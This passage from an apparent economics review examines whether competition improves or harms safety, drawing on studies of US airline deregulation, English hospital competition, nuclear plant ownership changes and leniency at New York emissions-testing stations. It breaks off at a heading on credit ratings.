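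Savage also noted that about three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when profitable airlines could replace old aircraft with safer jets more quickly. Once every airline had those jets, the link between profit and safety might have been weaker. The early 1980s brought a recession and severe losses at Pan American, Braniff and other well-known airlines, yet no passengers died in crashes in 1980 or 1986. Savage thought this was partly luck. He also suggested that safety might decline slowly, because a failing airline still has the crews it trained and the aircraft it maintained in better years. If so, accidents could increase long after the cuts that caused them.

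Other studies of profitability and accidents have mixed results. Golbe (1986) used 1960s data on 11 large airlines and found that higher profits went with slightly more accidents, but the link was not statistically significant. Evans used data on 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987, and his estimate was almost identical to Rose's. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability affects accidents, but no such effect in tests of those two variables alone.

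In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, 10 per cent of pilots said they were frequently under pressure to fly with equipment out of order in ways the rules did not allow, and another 40 per cent said this happened sometimes. Savage and Moses analysed the answers and found that pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say that training was inadequate and that maintenance had got worse. The union was not neutral about deregulation, but a general dislike of it would not by itself produce this difference between airlines.

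### What a crash costs an airline

Customers' freedom to leave can make competition improve safety, but only if they use it. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) examined what happened to airlines after 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. As Rose reports, when passengers were on board, the airline's shares lost about 1.3 per cent of their value on the first trading day afterwards. The average loss was about $12 million in 1990 prices. (Moses and Savage give $4.5 million from the same research, probably without adjusting for inflation.)

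Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before deregulation. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost traffic equal to 10 to 15 per cent of one month's business, spread over four months but mostly in the first two. This estimate is only marginally significant. It also implies an average revenue loss of over $100 million, far more than the fall in share values, and the airlines that lost the most traffic weren't the ones whose shares fell furthest. Rival airlines didn't clearly gain passengers or value.

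Investors may react more strongly to crashes that are the airline's fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that shares fell by about 2.3 per cent over two days after crashes due to pilot error, and by roughly half as much when the airline was not at fault, though the second figure is very imprecise. They estimated that higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of the loss after pilot error.

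These penalties look like a weak deterrent. An airline with 500,000 departures a year and the average fatal accident rate of 0.34 per million departures would expect 0.17 fatal accidents a year. If each crash cost its shareholders $12 million, halving that risk would save them about $1 million a year, which would not pay for much maintenance at an airline of that size.

However, Rose points out that a small reaction to a crash does not prove that reputation is useless. Even a careful airline may have an accident, so one crash may rightly change few opinions. Airlines might still fear that customers would punish them severely if they discovered lowered standards, and this fear might be why airlines seldom lower them. Studies of crashes cannot distinguish such a market from one in which passengers don't know which airlines are dangerous. But if market penalties are as weak as they look, the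 safety record after 1978 depended heavily on the FAA.

### ValuJet and the inspectors

On 11 May 1996, a DC-9 belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-fare airline, caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators traced the fire to chemical oxygen generators, canisters that become extremely hot when they produce oxygen. ValuJet's maintenance contractor had taken them out of other aircraft but had not fitted the required safety caps, and the canisters went into the hold with paperwork that described them as empty.

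The investigators blamed the contractor, but also ValuJet for failing to supervise it and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. Contracting out maintenance lets a new airline grow without building its own workshops. But the airline then has to check another company's work, and if it is saving money on repairs, it may be tempted to save on the checking too.

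The FAA had been short of inspectors for years. The number of large jet airlines grew from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the FAA's staff kept shrinking, as it had since the early 1970s. According to figures that Savage cites, the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that its staff left most routine inspections undone while they issued the certificates that new airlines need before they can fly. It began to reverse the trend in 1984 with a series of major audits, which led to large fines for some of the best-known airlines.

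Another wave of new airlines arrived in the early 1990s. By 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had published 31 reports in just over a decade that criticised the FAA's inspections. After a ValuJet plane crashed, the airline had to stop flying for a time and senior FAA officials retired or resigned. The government also ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation, which critics said had made the agency too friendly with the airlines it inspected.

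So competition can weaken the enforcement of minimum safety standards even if the standards stay the same, because each new firm adds to the inspectors' work. Moses and Savage described this failure of surveillance, which a government can prevent by hiring more inspectors. One crash cannot show how often such failures cause accidents, but the accident record for 1978–84, when inspections were scarcest, shows nothing unusual.

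### Deaths in the air and on the road

Savage roughly estimated that deregulation caused between 9 and 12 extra deaths a year in air travel: 1.3 from new airlines, 2.5 from airlines in financial trouble, and 5 to 8 from the replacement of jets by commuter aircraft on quieter routes. The ValuJet crash alone killed as many people as new airlines would in 85 years at his estimated rate, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular year.

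Lower fares also persuaded some people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous. Bylow and Savage estimated that deregulation cut fares by 8.6 per cent and increased flights by 6.7 per cent, which reduced driving between cities by 2.2 per cent. After accounting for airline passengers' generally safer driving, they calculated that this prevented about 200 to 300 road deaths a year. Rose considered an earlier estimate of 1,700 implausible because it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people switching from driving. Even the lower estimate is based on only 24 years of national data, but it is many times larger than the estimated loss of life in the air.

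The benefit came from cheaper tickets, so it isn't evidence that competition made airlines more careful. But a stricter safety rule could lead to more deaths overall if it made flying so expensive that enough people drove instead.

Flying has become much safer since then. Worldwide, fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. American airlines went almost sixteen years without a crash that killed dozens of people, until an airliner and a helicopter collided in Washington on 29 January 2025. The collision killed 67 people (Atlas Magazine, *IATA*, 2026), 64 of them on the airliner, PSA Airlines flight 5342 (ITTN, *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*).

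That collision and the crash of an Air India flight in June accounted for more than 77 per cent of the year's deaths on board aircraft worldwide. The global accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights in 2025, but ITTN reports that the fatality risk nearly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. Someone looking only at that year could conclude either that flying had become safer or that it had become more dangerous.

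## Hospitals: competition under fixed and negotiated prices

Many governments set a price for each hospital treatment, much as the United States controlled air fares before 1978. Hospitals then have to attract patients without cutting prices, ideally by offering better care. England has tried competition between hospitals twice, with negotiated prices in the 1990s and mostly fixed prices in the 2000s. Researchers judged both attempts mainly by how many patients died after heart attacks.

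### How the price rule changes the effect of competition

In *Death by Market Power* (2010), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper trace the theory of competition at fixed prices back to studies of regulated airlines and taxis. If the fixed price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, a hospital gains by improving its care to draw patients from its rivals. In the simplest version of the model, hospitals keep improving until none makes a profit.

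Suppose the government pays £5,000 for a hip replacement. A hospital spends £4,400 on each of its 1,000 patients, which leaves it a surplus of £600,000. Better nursing would cost another £100 per patient and cut the margin to £500, so the hospital would need more than 1,200 patients to increase its surplus. In a remote county, the improvement might attract 20 more patients, and the surplus would fall to £510,000. In a city with several hospitals, it might attract 300, and the surplus would rise to £650,000. The other city hospitals then improve their nursing too and win their patients back. Each ends up with 1,000 patients, better care and a surplus of £500,000. If spending another £100 per patient would again attract 300 patients, a hospital could raise its surplus to £520,000. Once the others matched it, each would earn £400,000. A third £100 would not be worth spending, because even with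 300 more patients the surplus would fall to £390,000.

The result depends on the price. At £4,300, the hospital loses £100 on every patient and has no financial reason to attract more. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* that a hospital concerned for its patients may already provide care so good that it loses money on each additional patient. If patients become free to choose their hospital, even this one may lower its quality to avoid attracting more of them.

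When prices are negotiated rather than fixed, a hospital can win business by cutting care that the buyer can't observe. Suppose a health authority buys 1,000 operations from whichever hospital offers the best terms, and it can see the price and the waiting time but not the quality of the nursing. Two hospitals each spend £4,400 per patient. One of them cuts £200 from nursing and offers to do the work for £4,300. It wins the contract and makes £100 per patient, so the other has to make similar cuts or lose the business. If the cuts cause two more deaths, the authority would probably have refused to save £100,000 that way had it known.

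But competition at negotiated prices need not lower quality. Propper (2018), in *Competition in health care*, explains that the effect on quality depends on how much buyers care about price. Patients with generous insurance hardly notice the price, so hospitals compete for their business on the aspects of quality these patients can see.

### The internal market of the 1990s

The National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and charges patients nothing for hospital care. In 1991 the government divided it into buyers and sellers. Local health authorities received budgets to buy care for their residents, and hospitals became self-governing trusts that competed for contracts. The contracts specified prices and numbers of patients, but waiting times were usually the only aspect of quality they covered. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down over the next two years and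 discouraged it after Labour won the 1997 election.

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) used these policy changes to study the effect of competition on deaths from heart attacks. It measured competition in three ways, all related to the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive, and followed death rates from 1991 to 1999. Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. This timing suggests that competition contributed to the gap. Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, where patients may be sicker for other reasons, but a permanent difference between cities and the countryside would not grow and shrink with government policy. A companion study, *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004), could not track the gap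 over time because it used a single average death rate for each hospital.

In the published version of the longer study, Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that competition shortened waiting times, while heart-attack deaths rose relative to less competitive areas. Hospitals seem to have focused on what the buyers could see. Propper and her co-authors acknowledge that care may have improved in other departments where demand was more sensitive to quality. If so, competition could even have raised quality overall.

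Another reason for caution is that the estimated harm is large for such a weak reform. Propper and her co-authors calculated that the higher death rates associated with competition more than offset the gains from new medical technology over the whole period. Yet Cooper and colleagues describe a near consensus that the internal market never gave hospitals strong financial incentives, and central government restricted what buyers and sellers could do.

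### Patient choice at fixed prices

From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned care a choice of at least four hospitals. From April 2008, patients could choose any qualified hospital in England. The government set a price for each type of treatment, and by 2006 more than 60 per cent of hospitals' income came from payments at these prices. Well-run hospitals could apply for a status that let them keep their surpluses, and managers of poorly performing hospitals could lose their jobs.

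Gaynor and colleagues found that hospitals with low death rates in 2003 gained more patients over the next four years than those with high death rates. More of the patients at the hospitals with low death rates had also bypassed their nearest hospital.

To estimate the effect on quality, they compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007 and measured competition by the HHI. An HHI based on where patients actually went could mislead, because an excellent hospital may attract everyone nearby and so look like a monopoly. They therefore used distance, illness and other characteristics that did not depend on a hospital's quality to predict where patients would go.

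After the reform, a 10 per cent lower HHI was associated with a 2.46 per cent lower death rate from heart attacks, for example 12.9 instead of 13.2 per cent. Deaths from all causes were about 0.7 per cent lower. Patients also went home sooner, and hospitals' spending did not change. Gaynor and colleagues estimated that the fall in concentration between 2003 and 2007 saved 3,354 years of life, equivalent to preventing about 330 deaths at roughly ten years each. They valued this at £227 million, about 0.2 per cent of the NHS's annual budget.

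Cooper and colleagues used records of 433,325 heart-attack patients treated at 227 hospital sites from 2002 to 2008. They drew a market around each family doctor's practice, wide enough to include 95 per cent of the journeys its patients made for a given planned operation. They measured competition as −ln(HHI), with the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, which equals the logarithm of the number of equal-sized hospitals that would produce the same HHI.

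From mid-2006, the death rate fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster for each additional standard deviation of competition. For the average market, an increase of one standard deviation is like going from two equal-sized hospitals to nearly four. Over two and a half years, the difference would add up to about 0.8 points. The national death rate fell from 15.6 to 12.0 per cent between 2002 and 2008, so most of the improvement had other causes.

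The two studies' estimates are close when converted to the same scale. But both cover the same reform and many of the same patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be.

| | Internal market, 1991–97 | Patient choice, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hospital | Mainly the local health authority | The patient, with a family doctor |
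| Price | Negotiated | Set by the government |
| Public information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, infections and, later, death rates |
| Heart-attack deaths where hospitals had more rivals | Higher | Fell faster |

The contrast fits the theory, but the price rule was only one of several differences between the reforms. Propper says researchers cannot yet tell how much each part of the reform contributed.

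### Why would choosing a hip surgeon save heart-attack patients?

When the government proposed extending the hospital market in 2011, Bevan and Skellern questioned in the *BMJ* whether the English studies supported its plans. One reason for doubt is that hospitals competed for planned operations, while the studies measured deaths from an emergency condition.

Deaths after heart attacks are a useful measure of hospital quality. They are fairly common, easy to measure and hard to hide, according to Mordoh's (2011) review of such measures. Ambulances generally take patients to the nearest hospital, so a hospital has little chance to improve its figures by attracting healthier patients. But it also can't win heart-attack patients by treating them better, so competition can save them only if it improves the whole hospital.

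Better management could have this effect. Governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where an election is likely to be tight, so these areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to the quality of care. Propper describes research by Bloom and colleagues (2015), who found that hospitals facing more competition for this reason were better managed, and that better-managed hospitals had better clinical results. Cooper and colleagues cite an estimate from the same research that management one standard deviation better is associated with a heart-attack death rate 0.66 points lower.

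A hospital that does well on one measure of quality is often not much better than other hospitals on the rest. Propper cites a comparison of 16 quality measures across English hospitals, in which the correlations between measures ranged from −0.16 to 0.32. Cooper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between heart-attack deaths and overall hospital deaths, which means that one accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the other.

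Studies of planned operations have found less benefit from competition. *How useful is competition in improving hospital performance?* (Black, 2014) describes a study by Feng and colleagues of hip replacements at 337 hospitals, which found no significant effect of competition on results as judged by patients' own reports of their health. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a systematic review, reports a study by Moscelli and co-authors, which found that hip and knee replacements got worse after the 2006 reform at public hospitals with more rivals, while heart bypass operations showed no effect. The suggested explanation was that hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements at the government's prices. If so, the result supports the fixed-price theory, which predicts that competition improves care only where the price covers the cost of treating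 another patient.

### Which patients count as heart attacks

Black also criticised the hospital records behind the main studies. He doubted that heart attacks are as easy to identify as researchers assumed, or that statistical adjustments can remove all the differences between hospitals' patients. A change in how doctors record diagnoses can make care look safer than it is. Suppose 130 of a hospital's 1,000 heart-attack patients die, a death rate of 13 per cent. If the hospital starts to include 100 milder cases, two of them fatal, the rate falls to 12 per cent (132 out of 1,100) although nobody has received better treatment.

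Payment per patient can encourage such changes because a more serious diagnosis often brings in more money. Gaynor and colleagues therefore left a common index of patients' other illnesses out of their main estimates, though adding it made little difference. New coding habits would bias the comparison only if they spread faster where hospitals had more rivals, which is possible because those hospitals faced more pressure to earn money.

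Other choices changed the results more. When the only controls were for permanent differences between hospitals, the estimated effect on heart-attack deaths in hospital was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The estimate also shrank by about 45 per cent, but stayed significant, when Gaynor and colleagues included small hospitals and gave more weight to large ones. The results for deaths from all causes were less sensitive to these choices.

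Early discharge can also make a hospital look safer, because a patient who dies at home does not count as a hospital death. Gaynor and colleagues therefore counted deaths in any location within 30 days for patients aged 35 to 74, and found an effect at least as large.

Moscelli and colleagues dealt with the coding problem by separating different types of heart attack and stroke. They also let the influence of patients' characteristics change after 2006, since medical care and coding practices were changing too. They studied patients aged 35 to 74 from 2002 to 2010:

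| Emergency | Patients | Estimated effect of the reform on deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 288,279 | No significant effect |
| Hip fracture | 91,005 | 0.62 percentage points lower |
| Stroke | 214,103 | No significant effect |

The effect for hip fractures is large compared with the average death rate of 3.5 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.22 percentage points, so the effect could be close to zero. The reform also seems to have reduced deaths from certain types of heart attack and stroke, which accounted for 3 per cent of heart-attack patients and 21 per cent of stroke patients. With so many types examined, some of these results may be due to chance.

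Planned hip replacements appear to have got worse where competition was stronger. This is odd because the staff who do them often treat hip fractures too, so hip-fracture patients are the emergency patients one would most expect competition for planned care to help. One possible explanation is that hospitals had reason to improve emergency care at the expense of planned care, as Skellern (2018) argued. If he is right, emergency death rates are a poor guide to the quality of the operations for which hospitals were competing.

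### A change that began before the reform

The main studies credit the 2006 reform with the improvement in areas with more hospitals, but *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality* (Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues, 2014) found that the change had started earlier. The paper estimated the effect of having more rivals separately for each year from 2002/3 to 2010/11. At first, hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates from heart attacks and hip fractures. This disadvantage shrank over time, with no obvious break in 2006 or in 2008, when the government extended choice. The effect of rivals also did not depend on how many local patients knew they could choose.

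Gaynor and colleagues tested for an earlier change by repeating their analysis for 2001 and 2003, and found none. But this test would miss a change mostly between 2003 and 2006, and their main comparison of 2003 with 2007 would include all of that change in the estimated effect of the reform. The result is harder to reconcile with that of Cooper and colleagues, who found no significant difference in trends before mid-2006 after allowing for patients' characteristics. The two teams defined markets differently and studied different age groups. Age seems to matter, because the effects on heart-attack deaths disappeared when Gravelle and colleagues included everyone over 35 rather than only those up to 74.

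A faster fall in deaths where hospitals compete more also doesn't prove that competition has become beneficial. Suppose the death rate falls from 15 to 12 per cent in areas with many hospitals and from 14 to 12 per cent in areas with few. Competition has stopped doing harm, but patients in areas with many hospitals are no safer than those in areas with few. Gravelle and colleagues' estimates for heart attacks look like this. In Gaynor and colleagues' graphs, however, death rates were higher in less concentrated markets than in more concentrated ones before the reform, and lower after it.

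An early start to the improvement would still fit the theory. The government phased in fixed prices from 2003, so negotiated prices were already becoming less important before patients had much choice. Gravelle and colleagues suggest this shift as one possible cause of the improvement. They estimate that the shrinking disadvantage of having rivals accounted for 0.37 points of the 2.65-point fall in heart-attack deaths over the whole period. Changes in the patients and in how their characteristics affected their risk contributed most.

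### Evidence from the United States

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65, also pays hospitals fixed prices. Kessler and McClellan (2000) studied Medicare heart-attack patients from 1985 to 1994. According to *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*, they found higher death rates in less competitive markets, particularly in the 1990s, but the results for the 1980s were ambiguous. Their estimates imply that moving from the most concentrated quarter of markets to the least concentrated would cut the one-year death rate by 3.37 percentage points. Gaynor and colleagues calculate a similar 3.61 points for England, although they measured deaths over a much shorter period.

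Competition may matter most for the sickest patients. Kessler and Geppert (2005) found that high-risk Medicare patients were more likely to die of a heart attack in highly concentrated markets, but low-risk patients were not. Hospitals facing more competition gave sicker patients more intensive treatment and healthier patients less intensive treatment.

Gowrisankaran and Town (2003) found nearly the opposite in the Los Angeles area. More competition for Medicare patients, whose prices are fixed, was associated with more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia. More competition for patients in health maintenance organisations, which are insurers that negotiate prices with hospitals and limit which ones their members can use, was associated with fewer. This is the reverse of what we would expect if competition simply improved quality under fixed prices and harmed it under negotiated ones.

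The level of the price may explain the Medicare result. Gowrisankaran and Town argued that Medicare paid Californian hospitals too little for treating heart attacks, so the hospitals had no reason to attract these patients. Shen (2003) found that cuts in Medicare payments led to more deaths, especially in competitive markets. The insurers may have cared or known enough about quality to stop hospitals from competing only on price.

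### When hospitals merge

Mergers test the same question in reverse, because they remove competitors. Propper reports that a wave of mergers in the United States raised prices and had mixed effects on quality. In England, the government merged many hospitals between 1997 and 2005, which reduced the median number in a local market from seven to five. Gaynor and co-authors (2012) followed these hospitals for up to eight years and found that their finances got worse, with no improvement in productivity, waiting times or clinical results. This is evidence against the usual promise that mergers improve care, but it does not show that these mergers harmed patients.

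Whitehouse and Schiraldi (2019), in *Does hospital competition reduce rates of patient harm in the English NHS?*, a working paper for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, measured patient harm by counting patients who suffered a fall, pressure ulcer, blood clot or urinary tract infection in hospital. These injuries are much more common than deaths and can happen in almost any department. The data covered eight specialties from 2013 to 2015, when patient choice was well established.

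Whitehouse and Schiraldi compared departments within the same NHS trust, the organisation that runs one or more hospitals, whereas most earlier studies compared hospitals or followed them over time. A trust might have four nearby competitors for orthopaedic surgery but only one for another specialty. Comparing its departments removes the influence of anything they share, such as the trust's finances or chief executive. They found that harm was more common in departments with fewer competitors. Their estimates imply that a merger would significantly increase harm if it left patients with no alternative, and would have a smaller effect if several competitors remained. They also calculated, more tentatively, that an average merger would cost the NHS another £2.5 million a year in treatment unless it benefited patients in some other way.

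These are predictions about hypothetical mergers, based on differences between departments rather than on outcomes before and after real mergers. Departments with few competitors may also treat more complicated cases. The heart-attack studies rely on a mechanism that this design excludes. If competition makes managers improve the whole hospital, every department benefits, and comparing departments won't reveal the effect. Both kinds of study could be right, but neither confirms the other's explanation.

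*'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019), from the British health charity the Health Foundation, concluded that the working paper's analysis could not substantiate the claim that it provided further evidence that competition benefits patients. The foundation added that many similar studies share the same approach and called for more rigorous designs. The dispute has practical consequences because the competition authority can block mergers. By the time of the working paper, the authorities had allowed all but one of the hospital mergers they had reviewed since 2010, even though most of these mergers left patients with only one or two trusts to choose from.

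### What competition needs in order to improve care

Competition can reward better care only if somebody can measure it. In the 1990s, buyers could compare waiting times but not death rates, and hospitals shortened waits. A published death rate is informative only if the hospital treats enough patients. The average hospital in Gaynor and colleagues' data treated 361 emergency heart-attack patients a year. At the average death rate, about 48 of them would die. Chance typically moves this number by about six either way, so in a single year a hospital with a death rate of 15 per cent may look no worse than average. For planned hip replacements, Cooper and colleagues put the death rate at 0.2 per cent in 2008, so a hospital doing 400 a year would average fewer than one death. Patients choosing a surgeon need other information, such as how well the surgeon's earlier patients can walk.

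Few people have the same hip replaced twice, so patients depend on what their family doctors have learned from earlier referrals. This works only if failures are frequent enough to reveal a pattern and small enough for the hospital to correct before many more patients suffer. Patients or their doctors must also choose between hospitals. In one survey only 45 per cent of patients remembered being offered a choice, though doctors may have chosen well for some of the others.

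The person who suffers from poor care must also have some influence over where the money goes. A patient choosing a hospital for a hip replacement wants to avoid infection, and studies that Whitehouse and Schiraldi cite show that waiting times, death rates and staffing affect where patients go. The health authorities of the 1990s spent money on patients' behalf but did not themselves suffer when care was poor.

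The evidence on English hospitals, like that on American airlines, comes from an industry with minimum safety standards. In an earlier review of hospitals' internal documents, the competition authority found that their boards discussed regulation much more often than competition.

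## Nuclear plants, emissions testers and credit raters: harm that falls on outsiders

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot choose a safer one. Its customers can't tell its electricity from any other, so they can't reward a careful operator. The neighbours therefore depend on the law, on liability, or on the owner having a private reason to be careful.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

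American electricity companies used to be local monopolies, and state commissions set their prices to cover their costs plus a fair return. In the late 1990s some states began to open electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some were independent producers, and others were unregulated subsidiaries of the same utility. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money quickly, while supporters expected them to manage the plants better.

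*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after reactors changed hands. An earlier version, a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), used a difference-in-differences design to compare these reactors with ones that stayed under price regulation. Before the transfers, the two groups had similar safety records, which had been changing at a similar pace.

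Meltdowns are too rare to count, so Hausman used five other measures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors:

| Safety measure | Estimated change after a transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | 17% fewer |
| Fires | 46% fewer |
| Formal enforcement actions by the NRC | 35% fewer |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | 25% lower |
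| Average radiation exposure per worker | 18% lower |

An operator would have trouble hiding an unplanned shutdown, because meters record the power a plant sends to the grid. The estimates for shutdowns, fires and enforcement are imprecise, but they rule out even a moderate increase.

The improvement is larger after adjusting for how much the reactors ran. Suppose a reactor used to run 80 per cent of the time and now runs 90 per cent, so it has an eighth more hours in which something can go wrong. If its unplanned shutdowns fall by 17 per cent in total, they fall by about 26 per cent per hour of operation. Hausman found larger falls in unplanned shutdowns and enforcement actions for a given amount of electricity, and both were statistically significant.

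Unplanned shutdowns and power changes account for much of the known risk of core damage from faults inside a plant, but not for external dangers such as floods. The estimates also combine the effects of everything that came with a plant's transfer. For example, a utility may have repaired a reactor to make it easier to sell, and buyers may have chosen the plants they were best able to run.

### Why an outage can make safety profitable

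A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. The market price depends on the running cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, which is rarely a reactor. Suppose the price is 4.05 cents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so each day of outage costs its owner about $450,000 in lost profit, not counting repairs.

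Under price regulation, a utility whose reactor broke down could run a more expensive plant in the meantime and pass much of the extra cost on to its customers. After a reactor was transferred out of price regulation, its owner bore the loss. Many faults that endanger the public also stop the plant, and a plant has to shut down if NRC-regulated safety equipment fails, so preventing such faults became more profitable. Entergy, which bought several reactors, once used the company jet to fly a specialist and his equipment from one plant to another to repair a generator.

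But the same $450,000 a day is a reason to hurry maintenance that requires a shutdown. Davis and Wolfram (2012), whom Hausman cites, found that reactors were available more of the time after a transfer, apparently because refuelling took less time. Faster refuelling could mean better organisation or less careful work. The safety data suggest better organisation, but nobody could have predicted that from theory, partly because regulated utilities had been able to pass on the cost of maintenance too.

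A plant's profit also reflects only some of the losses that a repair can prevent. Suppose a repair would cost $2.3 million, mostly in lost output, and would prevent $1 million of expected outage losses and $3 million of expected harm to the neighbours. The repair is worth doing, but an owner who counts only the plant's own losses will not do it.

This competition was also unusual in that owners did not have to win customers from anyone, since a reactor can sell all its output at the market price. The reform mainly made owners pay for their own outages. It also left them with wide profit margins, so in the terms of the charter-value argument they had plenty to lose. The results may not apply to plants that earn almost nothing, because their owners lose little when a reactor stops. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) noted that the American fleet was ageing and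 that some plants might have trouble staying profitable.

### When one accident threatens every operator

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators of American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and spreads good practice among them. According to a history that Hausman cites, they had realised that an incident at one plant could lead to the closure of all of them. Voters and politicians who lose confidence in nuclear power are unlikely to distinguish careful operators from careless ones, so a careful operator has reason to worry about its worst-run competitor, whereas most firms would be glad to see a competitor fail.

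The Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, also gives operators a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. In 2010, each operator had to buy $375 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, every operator had to contribute up to about $112 million for each of its reactors, and the federal government was responsible for the rest. With 104 reactors in the country, the shared pool came to about $11.6 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.12 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

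Pooling creates the same moral hazard as deposit insurance, because the company that caused the accident would pay only its own share. For a company with one reactor, that is less than 1 per cent of the pool, although the company would also lose an expensive reactor. INPO's inspections reduce the problem by letting the companies that share the bill see how the others run their plants.

INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups of reactors in Hausman's study, so the comparison cannot show how much either contributed to safety.

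### Why a driver's freedom to leave can increase pollution

In vehicle-emissions testing, the inspectors themselves compete. Federal rules require many American states to test cars for pollution, and most of these license private firms to do it. In New York, most testing stations are repair shops, and others are petrol stations and car dealers.

New York fixes the price of an emissions test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price. In theory, fixed prices should lead hospitals to compete by offering better care. They also lead testing stations to compete on quality, but many drivers want a test that their car will pass.

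*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) argues that an emissions-testing station is lenient mainly because it hopes to get repair work later. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs over $2,200 a year, and about half of that is typically gross profit. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year.

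A simple calculation with partly invented numbers shows how competition can change the decision. Suppose a regular customer is worth $1,100 a year to a station, and let *q* be the increase in the chance that the customer leaves if the car fails. If the station passes a dirty car, it has a chance *c* of being caught and paying a penalty *F*. Leniency pays if

*q* × 1,100 > *c* × *F*.

If the station is caught once in every 500 times it cheats and the penalty is $60,000, the expected penalty is $120. A station with no neighbours might have a *q* of 5 per cent, so an honest result would cost it $55, less than the expected penalty, and it stays honest. With several rivals on the same street, *q* might be 20 per cent and an honest result would cost $220, so cheating pays. In both cases, the station's calculation excludes the damage to other people's lungs.

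The value of *q* also depends on how strict rival stations are. If they are all strict, a driver whose car has failed gains little by leaving. Once one station becomes lenient, drivers can switch to it, and the others may then copy it to keep their customers.

### How researchers detected leniency

Bennett and colleagues could not observe cheating directly, so they looked for stations that passed more cars than expected, using 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They adjusted for make, model, age, mileage, neighbourhood and year of test. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average station had 1.6 others that close.

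| Group | Change in the pass rate for each additional nearby station |
|---|---|
| All tests | 0.09 percentage points higher |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | 0.25 points higher |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | No clear change |
| Established stations | 0.07 points higher |
| Stations in their first year | 0.29 points higher |

The difference between older and newer cars suggests how stations cheated. A car's computer records faults in its emissions controls and turns on a warning light. A mechanic can erase the record, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car. The test allowed two unset indicators in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in later models, which made the trick harder. If stations with many neighbours were just testing cleaner cars, they should have had higher pass rates for newer cars as well. However, newer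 cars fail less often, which leaves less room for leniency. Comparing only the 2000 and 2001 models would have been more convincing.

The results for new stations and luxury cars also fit the explanation. New stations need customers badly, and about three-quarters of them closed within two years. Without nearby competitors, they were slightly stricter than established stations, but their pass rates rose much faster as the number of competitors increased. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to change stations, and competition had no significant effect on their cars' results.

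Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise when there were more stations nearby, and the estimates imply that they fell by about 0.8 points for each additional one. Competition for customers cannot explain that fall, so vehicles in crowded districts probably differ in ways the data do not capture, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

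The effect is small. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional competitor turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor seems to have had about three times the average effect, but pass rates kept rising until there were five or six. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition within 0.2 miles added about 39,000 passes over the four years, or about 2 per cent of all recorded failures. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Those studies mostly covered an older test that was easier to cheat, but they suggest that much of the leniency had other causes or came from competition with stations farther away.

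The worst 1 per cent of cars produce about 20 per cent of all emissions, so a few dirty cars can still do a lot of damage. Bennett and colleagues calculate that the extra passes were equivalent to putting another million cars on the road. Their estimate looks too high, because it adds up four years of passes and assumes that all these cars were among the worst. The researchers acknowledge that the study cannot prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open.

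Competition may also encourage cheating by the firms whose products are tested. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

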